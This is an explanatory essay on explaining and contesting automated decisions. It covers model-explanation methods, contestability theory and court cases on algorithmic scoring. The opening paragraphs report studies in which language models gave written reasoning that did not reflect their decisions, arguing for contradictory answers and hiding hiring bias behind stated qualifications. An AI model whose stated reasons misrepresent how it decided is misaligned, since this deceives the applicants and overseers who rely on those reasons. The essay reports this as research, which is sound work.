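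Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates when they planted no hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked a model whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X, and looked for cases where it systematically gave the same answer to both and argued for each. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

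*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, comes closest to testing a real decision about people. Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job applicants whose apparent race and gender varied. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a rejected candidate who asked for the reasons would have read about qualifications and experience.

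These experiments don't show how often a refusal letter would be wrong. They tested models that are now outdated, mostly on artificial questions, and the rates depend heavily on the test. They also examined reasoning that the models wrote before answering. A letter written after the decision has even less connection to how the decision was made, so it is unlikely to be more reliable.

Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing one thing about a candidate and running the model again, rather than by reading its reasons. Their method suggests a better way for deployers to check a refusal letter before sending it. If the stated reason is a gap in employment, staff can remove the gap from the file and see whether the recommendation changes. A single rerun may mislead if the model's answers vary between runs, but several reruns would cost little.

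### Whether the human standard is enough

People also give reasons that did not determine their decisions, as the social workers in Snow's study seem to have done, so it is reasonable to ask why machines should be held to a higher standard.

*What's in the Box?* (2021), by Henrik Palmer Olsen, Jacob Livingston Slosser and Thomas Hildebrandt, argues that a public body should not have to describe the mathematics of its software, provided that its decision comes with the legal reasons that a human decision would need. They distinguish a causal explanation, which describes the process that produced a decision, from a legal one, which shows how the facts and the law justify it. Nobody asks a caseworker to describe the activity in her brain, and they argue that software should be treated the same way.

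Their main example is a Danish parent who claims compensation for lost earnings while caring for a sick child. The authority refuses because the child's illness does not count as "serious" under the statute. A proper explanation would name the illness, state what the law requires and explain how the requirement applies to the illness. The parent could then dispute the diagnosis or the reading of the law without knowing anything about the software. Danish law permits standard wording in such letters, but the wording must still be truthful and refer to the circumstances of the case.

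They propose what they call an administrative Turing test to keep machine drafts up to this standard. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a computer from a person. A caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which is which, chooses the more convincing draft, finishes it and signs it. The finished decision then becomes training material for the algorithm.

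They also suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the authority randomly assigns some cases to human drafters and the rest to the algorithm. Under either arrangement, people keep writing some decisions from scratch. Otherwise the algorithm would either learn from its own output or keep relying on an ageing set of cases, and it might go on refusing parents whose child has a condition that doctors have only recently begun to diagnose. Keeping human drafters addresses part of Alkhatib and Bernstein's worry about unusual cases.

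The argument works well for decisions like the Danish one. If the illness doesn't meet the statutory test, the refusal is right, whatever led the software to draft it. If the illness does meet the test, the parent can use the letter to show that. The reasons matter because they have to support the decision, and a court can check whether they do.

Olsen and colleagues' argument works less well for the loan. No statute sets out who deserves credit, and the bank's own rule depends on its model's estimate, so showing whether the bank applied that rule correctly requires looking at what produced the applicant's estimate. A letter citing her modest income might seem to give a good reason for a human banker to refuse, yet still hide the two late payments that weren't hers. Olsen and colleagues do limit their argument mainly to legal decisions in public administration that rely on written files and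 earlier cases.

An authority with discretion to decide either way can give a sound legal reason for refusing one person while its software favours others for reasons that nobody would defend. The refusal letter would look fine by itself. Comparing many decisions could reveal the pattern, and *What's in the Box?* suggests that software could help with this.

A weakness of the blind test is that the official rewards the draft that convinces her, and language models are very good at writing convincing drafts. If she reads only the two drafts, she may pick the more fluent one and so train the system to write more like it. She would have to compare each draft with the file, which takes much of the time the software was meant to save. The proposal dates from 2021, before language models could draft most such letters well, and it outlines a trial without reporting any results.

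### How people react to empty explanations

Applicants may not easily recognise an empty explanation, which would make them less likely to complain and give deployers less reason to improve their letters. The best-known evidence that people overlook empty reasons is an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which somebody asked to push in front of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

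For 20 pages, however, 24% of people agreed when given the empty reason, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when given the real one. People apparently paid attention to the reason when the favour was larger. Being refused a loan matters much more than waiting for 20 copies, so the well-known finding that an empty reason works for a small favour may not apply to refusal letters.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software. They showed 30 people a program that recommended food and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but the groups were small and little was at stake in a meal suggestion.

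A study of explanation styles is more relevant to refusals. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), made up cases in which a computer turned someone down for a loan or a promotion, charged her more for car insurance, froze her bank account or moved her off an overbooked flight. They wrote four kinds of explanation:

- how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person;
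- how different a factor would have had to be to change the result;
- a similar past customer and what happened to her;
- the share of people of the same age, sex or occupation who got the better result.

The last kind is close to a general explanation, because everyone in the same groups would receive the same figures. One of 19 people interviewed complained that such a statistic "gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with".

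The online results were less clear. In one experiment, 325 people each saw a dozen cases, with only one style of explanation or none. They rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style made little difference, with a significant effect on only two ratings, the fairness of the process in the loan cases and whether the factors were appropriate. The differences were clear in a second experiment, where 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. The example of a similar customer did worst, particularly compared with the explanation of what would have changed the result.

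People could tell the explanations apart when they could compare them, but a refused applicant usually has only one letter. She may accept a poor explanation because she has never seen a better one. She might see several letters if she applies to several lenders, as Binns and colleagues point out, but someone refused a benefit has only one agency to apply to.

Their participants also liked to hear what the person could do differently, and some found a refusal more acceptable if the explanation offered an alternative, such as borrowing less. This preference could also lead people to accept a mistaken refusal. The cases were fictional, and the researchers measured whether people thought a decision was just but did not test whether they could find an error in it.

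Later experiments with loan decisions found somewhat more benefit from explanations. In *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues (2022) varied how much they told people about an automated refusal or approval. The amount of information affected whether people felt adequately informed, and those who did tended to trust the system more. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the decision on 267 people. Explanations made people feel better informed, while the chance to contest made the process seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

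These results should worry anyone who judges refusal letters by customer satisfaction. A bank that tests two versions of a letter and keeps the one that brings fewer complaints could be choosing the one that leaves more people content with decisions they could have overturned. A better trial would put known errors into some of the files and count how many people find them.

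## What explanations of a model can show about one decision

A bank can't write an accurate refusal letter until it knows what in the applicant's file produced her estimate. With a scorecard, an employee can see this from the points. A model that combines hundreds of inputs doesn't assign points, so the bank runs a second program that changes the inputs and records how the output changes. This produces a *model explanation*, a technical account of which inputs influenced the model's output, usually computed after the output.

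A model explanation covers one person's case, so it is more specific than a general explanation. It may still not show that person whether the decision was wrong.

### Four methods applied to the loan

Suppose the model in the loan example uses only two facts, the number of late payments and yearly income in thousands of euros:

estimate = 0.78 − 0.04 × late payments + 0.01 × (income − 30)

The applicant earns €30,000 and has three late payments on file, so the model gives her a score of 0.66. With one late payment, her score would be 0.74. Nobody needs software to explain a model this simple, but its simplicity makes the explanation methods easy to check.

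**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change to the applicant's file that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a program that searches for the smallest such change. Suppose the program finds that either reducing her late payments from three to one or raising her income from €30,000 to €35,000 would have been enough. Because these changes are in different units, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each by how much that fact typically varies in the data. If income typically varies by €10,000 and late payments by one, the income change counts as 0.5 and the late-payment change as 2, so the bank tells her about income. If its customers' incomes typically vary by only €2,000, the income change counts as 2.5, so the bank tells her about late payments instead.

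Their tests show how much the choice of distance measure can change the explanation. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what changes would have given one slightly above-average student an average prediction. With one measure, the student's earlier grade average had to fall from 3.1 to 1.5, while the entrance exam score barely changed. With another, the grade average fell only to 3.0 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34.

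**LIME** fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one file. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a program that makes many altered copies of the file, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is its weight. In the loan example, g would show that each late payment lowers the estimate by 0.04 and each extra €1,000 of income raises it by 0.01. Here g would match the model exactly, because the model is itself a straight-line formula. If a model curves sharply even near the file, no straight line will fit it well. The program can measure how badly the line fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting this to the user. *Why Should You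 Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting procedure has its own sources of uncertainty.

**SHAP**, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the gap between a person's estimate and an average estimate among the facts in her file. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose that applicants have 0.5 late payments and an income of €32,000 on average, so their average estimate is 0.78. Replacing their late payments with hers lowers the average to 0.68, and then replacing their income with hers lowers it to 0.66. In the opposite order, the steps are 0.78, 0.76 and 0.66. SHAP averages the effect of each fact over all the orders:

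late payments: ½ × [(0.68 − 0.78) + (0.66 − 0.76)] = −0.10

income: ½ × [(0.66 − 0.68) + (0.76 − 0.78)] = −0.02

The order makes no difference here. It would if the model penalised late payments more heavily at low incomes.

**Anchors** are short rules that always, or nearly always, settle the decision for anyone who fits them. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by the inventors of LIME, describes a search for the shortest rule that meets a chosen level of reliability. "At least two late payments and an income of €30,000 or less" is an anchor for the loan refusal, because nobody who fits it can score above 0.70. With her true record of one late payment, the applicant would not fit it. But an anchor doesn't show what the model would decide for people outside the rule, so she still wouldn't know that the bank would have lent to her.

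### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging what a deployer did.

- The *normatively correct* decision about person i is d*(i) = y(i). For a loan, y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with her true facts x would repay, and τ is the bank's threshold.
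- The *actual* decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. It uses the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded facts x̃.

"Normatively" refers only to the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is a good one. In the loan example, τ is 0.70 and the actual decision is 0. If the model is right about people with one late payment, the epistemically correct decision is 1. Nobody can know yet whether the applicant would repay, and nobody can observe p(x), which the bank can only estimate.

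From these definitions they build four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | Definition | What it would mean for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d*(i) | She would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | People with her true record repay often enough to qualify. |
| Somewhere contestability | d̂ ≠ d for some file close to hers | The model decides wrongly about her or somebody similar. |
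| Somewhere inaccuracy | p̂ ≠ p for some file close to hers | An estimate is off, perhaps by too little to change any decision. |

If her file is accurate, each of the lower three levels implies the one below it. Normative contestability is not part of this sequence. For example, if she is one of the roughly one in four people with an estimate of 0.74 who would not repay, the refusal was epistemically wrong but normatively right.

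The reasoning also fails if the file is wrong. Even if the model is accurate for every possible file, the refusal could be a mistake because the bank ran the model on somebody else's late payments.

### When an explanation conflicts with common sense

Legal scholars have hoped that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with what they know about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The explanation method LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more improved the applicant's chances.

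Most people would say that two nearly identical applications should get the same decision. If that is right, at least one of these two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Perhaps the bank was right to refuse to lend 1,344 and would have been wrong to lend 1,382. The applicant has shown an error close to her own case, which gives her only a starting point for contesting the refusal.

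Most people would also say that asking for a larger loan shouldn't help. A conflict with this rule shows even less, as another of their examples demonstrates. One person's true probability of repaying is 0.6, and the model estimates 0.8. A slightly better-placed person has a true probability of 0.7, and the model estimates 0.6. The model ranks the two people in the wrong order, but with a threshold of 0.5 it correctly approves both.

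The argument also works only if the applicant's common-sense rule is true. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment, so the bank can reply that the rule doesn't apply.

The proof is weaker for anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues consider rules of the form "anyone with these facts should get the loan", and conclude that a conflict between such a rule and an anchor again shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case. But if the rule is correct and the applicant herself satisfies it, her own refusal was wrong. Their counterexample doesn't cover this case, because the person in it falls outside the rule. This does little to make anchors more useful, since she could make the same argument from the rule and the refusal alone. Rules that strong are also rare. For example,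 a high salary doesn't justify a loan if the applicant's debts are even higher.

The tree that refused 1,344 was a poor model. It classified 68% of the test applicants correctly, but 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The example illustrates the logic but is little evidence of how often a real lender's model behaves this way.

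Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a more general result. They start with all the models that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows, and remove those that the refusal rules out. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down further how the model could treat a random sample of other cases. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values are not informative. Neither are anchors with exceptions, or counterfactuals that might not be the closest ones, which in practice means nearly all counterfactuals. A deep enough tree can match the explanation at one point and do anything elsewhere, even if the applicant collects more explanations. Knowing that the tree is shallow does help, so they recommend that deployers tell people how complex the model is along with the explanation.

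This result matters less for somebody with an error in her file. She only needs to predict what the model would do with her corrected file, not how it treats a random sample of people. She can learn this from "One late payment would have given 0.74", however complicated the model is, but not from "An income of €35,000 would have given 0.71".

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence should lead a deployer to reverse a decision by its own standards.

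**Wrong recorded facts** are the simplest case. For example, correcting the late payments raises the estimate from 0.66 to 0.74. The proof for this case assumes that the model decides correctly about everyone, but the applicant only needs it to be right about people with her true record. To gather this evidence, she has to see the recorded facts and, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, test a limited number of alternatives on the model.

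**Overlooked facts** can reverse a decision even if the file and the model are both right. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same file, which correctly records three late payments, and 66 of them would repay. The bank is right to refuse them all on that information. But 20 of them paid late only because an employer's payroll system failed, and 18 of those 20 would repay. An applicant who can prove he is one of those 20 has a 90% chance of repaying, well above the threshold.

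Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using additional evidence never leads to more wrong decisions, on average, if the probabilities are estimated perfectly. If wrong decisions are simply counted, this holds at a threshold of 50% but can fail at others. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying. It approves 200 applicants who each have a 72% chance, and 56 of the loans go bad. New evidence then divides the applicants into 100 with a 69% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank now refuses the first group, 69 of whom would have repaid, and makes 25 bad loans to the second, so its errors rise from 56 to 94.

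The theorem still holds if we count costs instead. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense for a bank that puts the cost of a bad loan at 7 units and the cost of turning away a good customer at 3. With those costs, the total falls from 392 units to 382. The bank therefore has a reason to consider new evidence, but it can't promise that more applicants will get the right answer.

The bank has no statistics on payroll failures, so the man has to persuade somebody that his letter changes his chances enough. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. The evidence can be more conclusive in a cheating case, because the school is judging something that has already happened.

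**Predictive multiplicity** means that equally accurate models give different decisions about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts it. With a different number, the bank might have got an equally accurate model that approved her. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 62 refuse her while 38 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 38 of the models are wrong, so a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 38% chance of deciding her case wrongly.

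This figure describes the bank's way of producing models. It does not mean that her refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong. If refusing was correct, the 38 models that approved her are the faulty ones, and the bank happened to use a sound one. But the split does show that the data and the bank's expertise were not enough to determine the decision in her case. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its model to the other 38, chance may have decided the outcome.

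The strength of this ground should depend on why the models' results differ. If all 100 estimates lie between 0.69 and 0.71, her case is close to the threshold, and any threshold will produce such cases. If they range from 0.50 to 0.90, the bank doesn't really know what kind of borrower she is. Freiesleben and colleagues count both as multiplicity, and their proof does not establish how large a split between the models should overturn a refusal. If the bank approved everyone for whom the models gave different decisions, it would in effect set a lower threshold for people who are hard to assess.

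The bank also has to train enough models. If it trained only three, there would be about a 24% chance (0.62³) that all three would refuse her and the bank would report no disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random, without regard to the applicant's facts, which would prevent a bank from selecting models that agree about her.

### The deployer chooses the explanation

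SHAP identified late payments as the main factor because the bank compared the applicant with all applicants. As with the scorecard, a different comparison group can change the answer. Suppose the approved customers also average 0.5 late payments but earn €45,000 on average.

| Comparison group | Average estimate | Effect of late payments | Effect of income | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.78 | **−0.10** | −0.02 | 0.66 |
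| Approved customers | 0.91 | −0.10 | **−0.15** | 0.66 |

The bank could truthfully write "late payments weighed most" or "income weighed most", depending on the group. Only the first letter gives her a reason to check the entry that is wrong. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the gap has certain desirable properties, but their result doesn't determine which group the bank should use.

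Different methods also give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between explanations. They then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction about one person. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first of twelve facts, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth. They also found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in the German loan data.

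The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a person, the explanations could differ. A bank that picks one of several equally accurate models is therefore also picking the explanations in its letters, perhaps without knowing it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which lets the builder control how much the methods disagree. This may be useful to engineers, but agreement between two methods should give an applicant little reassurance if the builder trained the model to produce it.

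Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom matters most when the two sides have opposed interests. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most revealing explanation and can try several, but a bank answering a customer who may challenge it has no such incentive. An outside examiner could confirm that the bank had run its software properly, but couldn't show that it had chosen the wrong explanation, because several are defensible. They conclude that these methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain. In their view, an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly.

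They also claim that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output. The two comparison groups show that this is right for the question "which fact weighed most?" The claim is too broad if it also covers "what would the model's output have been with one late payment?", which has one correct answer. Their advice to test the model directly depends on such questions having definite answers.

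*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes how even a well-meaning bank ends up making choices on the applicant's behalf. It identifies four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few facts.

- *People can change the stated fact by itself.* An applicant who finds a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment, and the bank may refuse her again.
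- *The data show how to compare different facts.* One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different explanations.
- *The facts matter only for this decision.* Staying in a job to qualify for credit could mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere.
- *The model is stable, responds in a consistent direction and has only two outcomes.* Lenders retrain their models, and they set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans.

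Most of these problems affect recourse more than contestation, but the bank can use its power to choose in its own interests. If it explains how an applicant could qualify for a loan, it has to pick an interest rate, and it might pick the most profitable one. The applicant may not realise that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan.

Barocas and colleagues say deployers should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the interest of the person the decision is about. From such a disclosure, the applicant would learn which comparison group the bank used, but not that her file records three late payments.

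### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but Wachter and colleagues read it as not requiring an organisation to say which records influenced a decision. Someone might therefore have to check tens of thousands of items for errors. If a counterfactual shows that a different income would have changed the decision, they can start by checking their recorded income.

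The counterfactual format proposed by Wachter and colleagues also shows people the data the deployer recorded about them. Their example letter begins "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000", and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. An applicant who earns £50,000 can see the mistake without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues want deployers to provide counterfactuals for all automated decisions, including favourable ones and those that involved a person. The CJEU later suggested telling people whether different data would have led to a different result, which fits this proposal but covers fewer decisions.

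Wachter and colleagues use counterfactuals to find errors in the file. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument doesn't refute this use, because it is about whether an explanation can prove that the model made an error.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. In the law school test, the changes the program found for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues add that programs designed to suggest easy changes may hide the influence of facts that nobody can change.

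The main weakness is that a counterfactual can reveal errors only in the facts it mentions, so a letter about income won't prompt the applicant to check the record of late payments. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may concern correct data, and recommend giving people several different ones. That would be enough in the loan example, where the model uses two facts. When a model uses more than 100, the bank still has to guess which ones an applicant might dispute, and she may be the only person who knows.

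## What happens when the person appeals

An appeal lets the applicant tell the bank which record she disputes. In the loan example, suppose she received only the main-factor letter and writes back that she has paid late only once. An employee opens her file and sees three late payments, an estimate of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.70. The figures are consistent with one another, so the employee replies, "We have reviewed your application and confirmed that we applied our lending criteria correctly."

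The bank could send that sentence to anyone whose appeal it rejects. The employee may have looked at her case carefully, but checked only whether the refusal followed from the file. Running the model again would not help, because the same file gives 0.66 every time. To find the error, somebody has to compare the file with an outside source, such as a statement from her lender. Rebecca Sheppard sent the credit bureaus such documents, but the bureaus never addressed them.

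### Accuracy on average

The employee might also reply that the model is right about 90% of the people it refuses. A lender can only estimate that figure, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the figure is correct, 900 of every 1,000 refusals are right and 100 are wrong. So before the applicant sends any evidence, the bank has good reason to think it was right to refuse her.

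An applicant can show that her refusal was probably wrong by sending evidence that wrongly refused people are much more likely to have. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refused applicants were wrongly refused, and that 60 of them could produce a lender's letter contradicting the file, but only 9 of the other 900 could. Of the 69 people with such a letter, 60 were wrongly refused, or 87%. An applicant who sends one was therefore probably wrongly refused, even though the model's overall accuracy is unchanged.

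The model's accuracy matters more if her evidence is weak. She might write only that she is reliable, but 80 of the wrongly refused people and 450 of the rightly refused would write the same. Only 15% of those 530 people were wrongly refused, so the bank could reasonably stand by its decision. Average accuracy therefore helps a reviewer judge how strong the evidence needs to be, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence.

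Average accuracy is also directly relevant when somebody argues that an organisation should not use a model at all. American courts have dealt with both kinds of complaint, often in the same case.

### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. All three, on a scale of one to ten, showed a high risk.

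The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

Loomis could see the bars and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. He asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, that they described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his gender into account.

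The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence, and later said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

The court did bar judges from treating the score as the deciding factor. It also required any report containing a score to warn that the developer keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need regular monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

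Unlike the loan applicant, Loomis could see the recorded facts, because he had the list of answers. But suppose the list had the wrong number of arrests and the true number was seven. Loomis could have proved the error, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether correcting it would lower any of the three bars.

The warnings don't fill this gap, because they are the same for every defendant. They give a judge reason to trust COMPAS less, but the judge still can't tell whether this defendant's score is too high or too low. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't account for.

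The court also cited a 2010 California study in which the general reoffending scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools. A value of 0.70 usually means that if you pick one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the person who reoffended has the higher score about 70% of the time. That is some evidence in favour of the scale, but it adds fairly little to what the judge already knows about one man from reading his record.

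### The Houston teachers' scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by their students' test results. SAS, a software company, compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district considered teachers who scored −2 or below ineffective, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them.

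The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students showing how much of each student's teaching they were responsible for. Some teachers received letters proposing to dismiss them for "insufficient academic growth as reflected by value-added scores". SAS kept its formulas secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district never checked the scores.

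The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen, but told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change every other teacher's result. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access than any teacher had.

The teachers' union and nine teachers asked the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas to stop the school district from using the scores to end contracts. The court's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but they couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeal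 court had found this unfair. The Texas court agreed that the teachers also needed a way to check their own results, and it let their claim about unfair procedure go forward.

Their other claims failed. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable for a rational employer to use, but one of their own experts accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district could therefore adopt the scores, but a teacher facing dismissal over one was still entitled to check it.

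The court did not order SAS to reveal its formulas. It reasoned that if a secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the public body should give up the policy and the company can keep its secret. The CJEU instead has a judge or regulator examine the secret and decide how much the person may see.

Loomis also faced a secret formula, but he could see the facts behind his score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. In Houston, the district sometimes gave the score as its reason for dismissing a teacher, and it conceded that teachers could not verify their scores. The Houston ruling was not a final judgment, and in October 2017 the district settled, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using the method (*Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, American School & University, 2017).

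### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and software calculates a budget from the assessment. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments for other needs.

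In 2011 Idaho cut many people's budgets, and some of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The department's notices did not explain the cuts properly. One notice it proposed during the case would have told people that their budgets had changed "because of a combination" of changes in their needs, their results on a behaviour test, the software and Idaho law.

In a 2014 *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected this version as "nothing more than the general explanation" that several factors may have affected a person's budget. The department replied that it also sent people their answers from both years so they could compare them. But the software did not use every answer, and people would have had to guess which ones mattered. Winmill held that the department had to do this work itself. Presumably it could easily have done so by subtracting one year's calculation from the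 next, item by item.

He added that a standard notice might have been enough if a change in the law had cut everyone's budget in the same way, but these notices were for people whose own circumstances had supposedly changed.

The appeal process had the same fault. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), a programme manager reviewed each appeal and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No rule defined that phrase. If the manager refused, the department told the person but gave no reasons. The person could then go to a hearing, but the hearing officer could only send the case back, not change the budget.

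People also could not use their behaviour test booklet as evidence at the hearing, because a publisher held the copyright. They could look at particular answers but not copy them, even though a few points on the test could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

The department defended its software by pointing out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The department's own staff estimated that the software gave too little to 10% to 15% of people, or hundreds of people.

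Even that estimate may have been too low. The department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. It had told the court earlier in the case that 10% to 15% of participants appealed, so its staff may have been counting only complaints. Many people would have struggled to complain. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

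The court found that both the software and the appeals violated the right to due process. It ordered the department to draw up plans to improve and regularly test the software, define "health and safety", find a competent helper for everyone who appealed, and let people use the test materials in appeals. Winmill's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (June 2016) confirmed people's right to inspect and copy information about how the department set budgets.

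Winning did not bring the participants a quick remedy. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state has still not introduced a fair system, although the parties settled in 2016. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry.

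Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with similar past patients. Medicare's rules require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

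The plaintiffs make several allegations:

- UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide how much care to cover, and employees who departed from its estimates risked losing their jobs.
- The company knew that the tool was inaccurate, because appeals reversed over 90% of denied claims and over 80% of refusals to approve care in advance.
- Only about 0.2% of patients appealed.
- When a patient won, the company immediately sent another denial. It also paid the few claims that got near the end of the appeals process, so that no patient could complete it and go to court.

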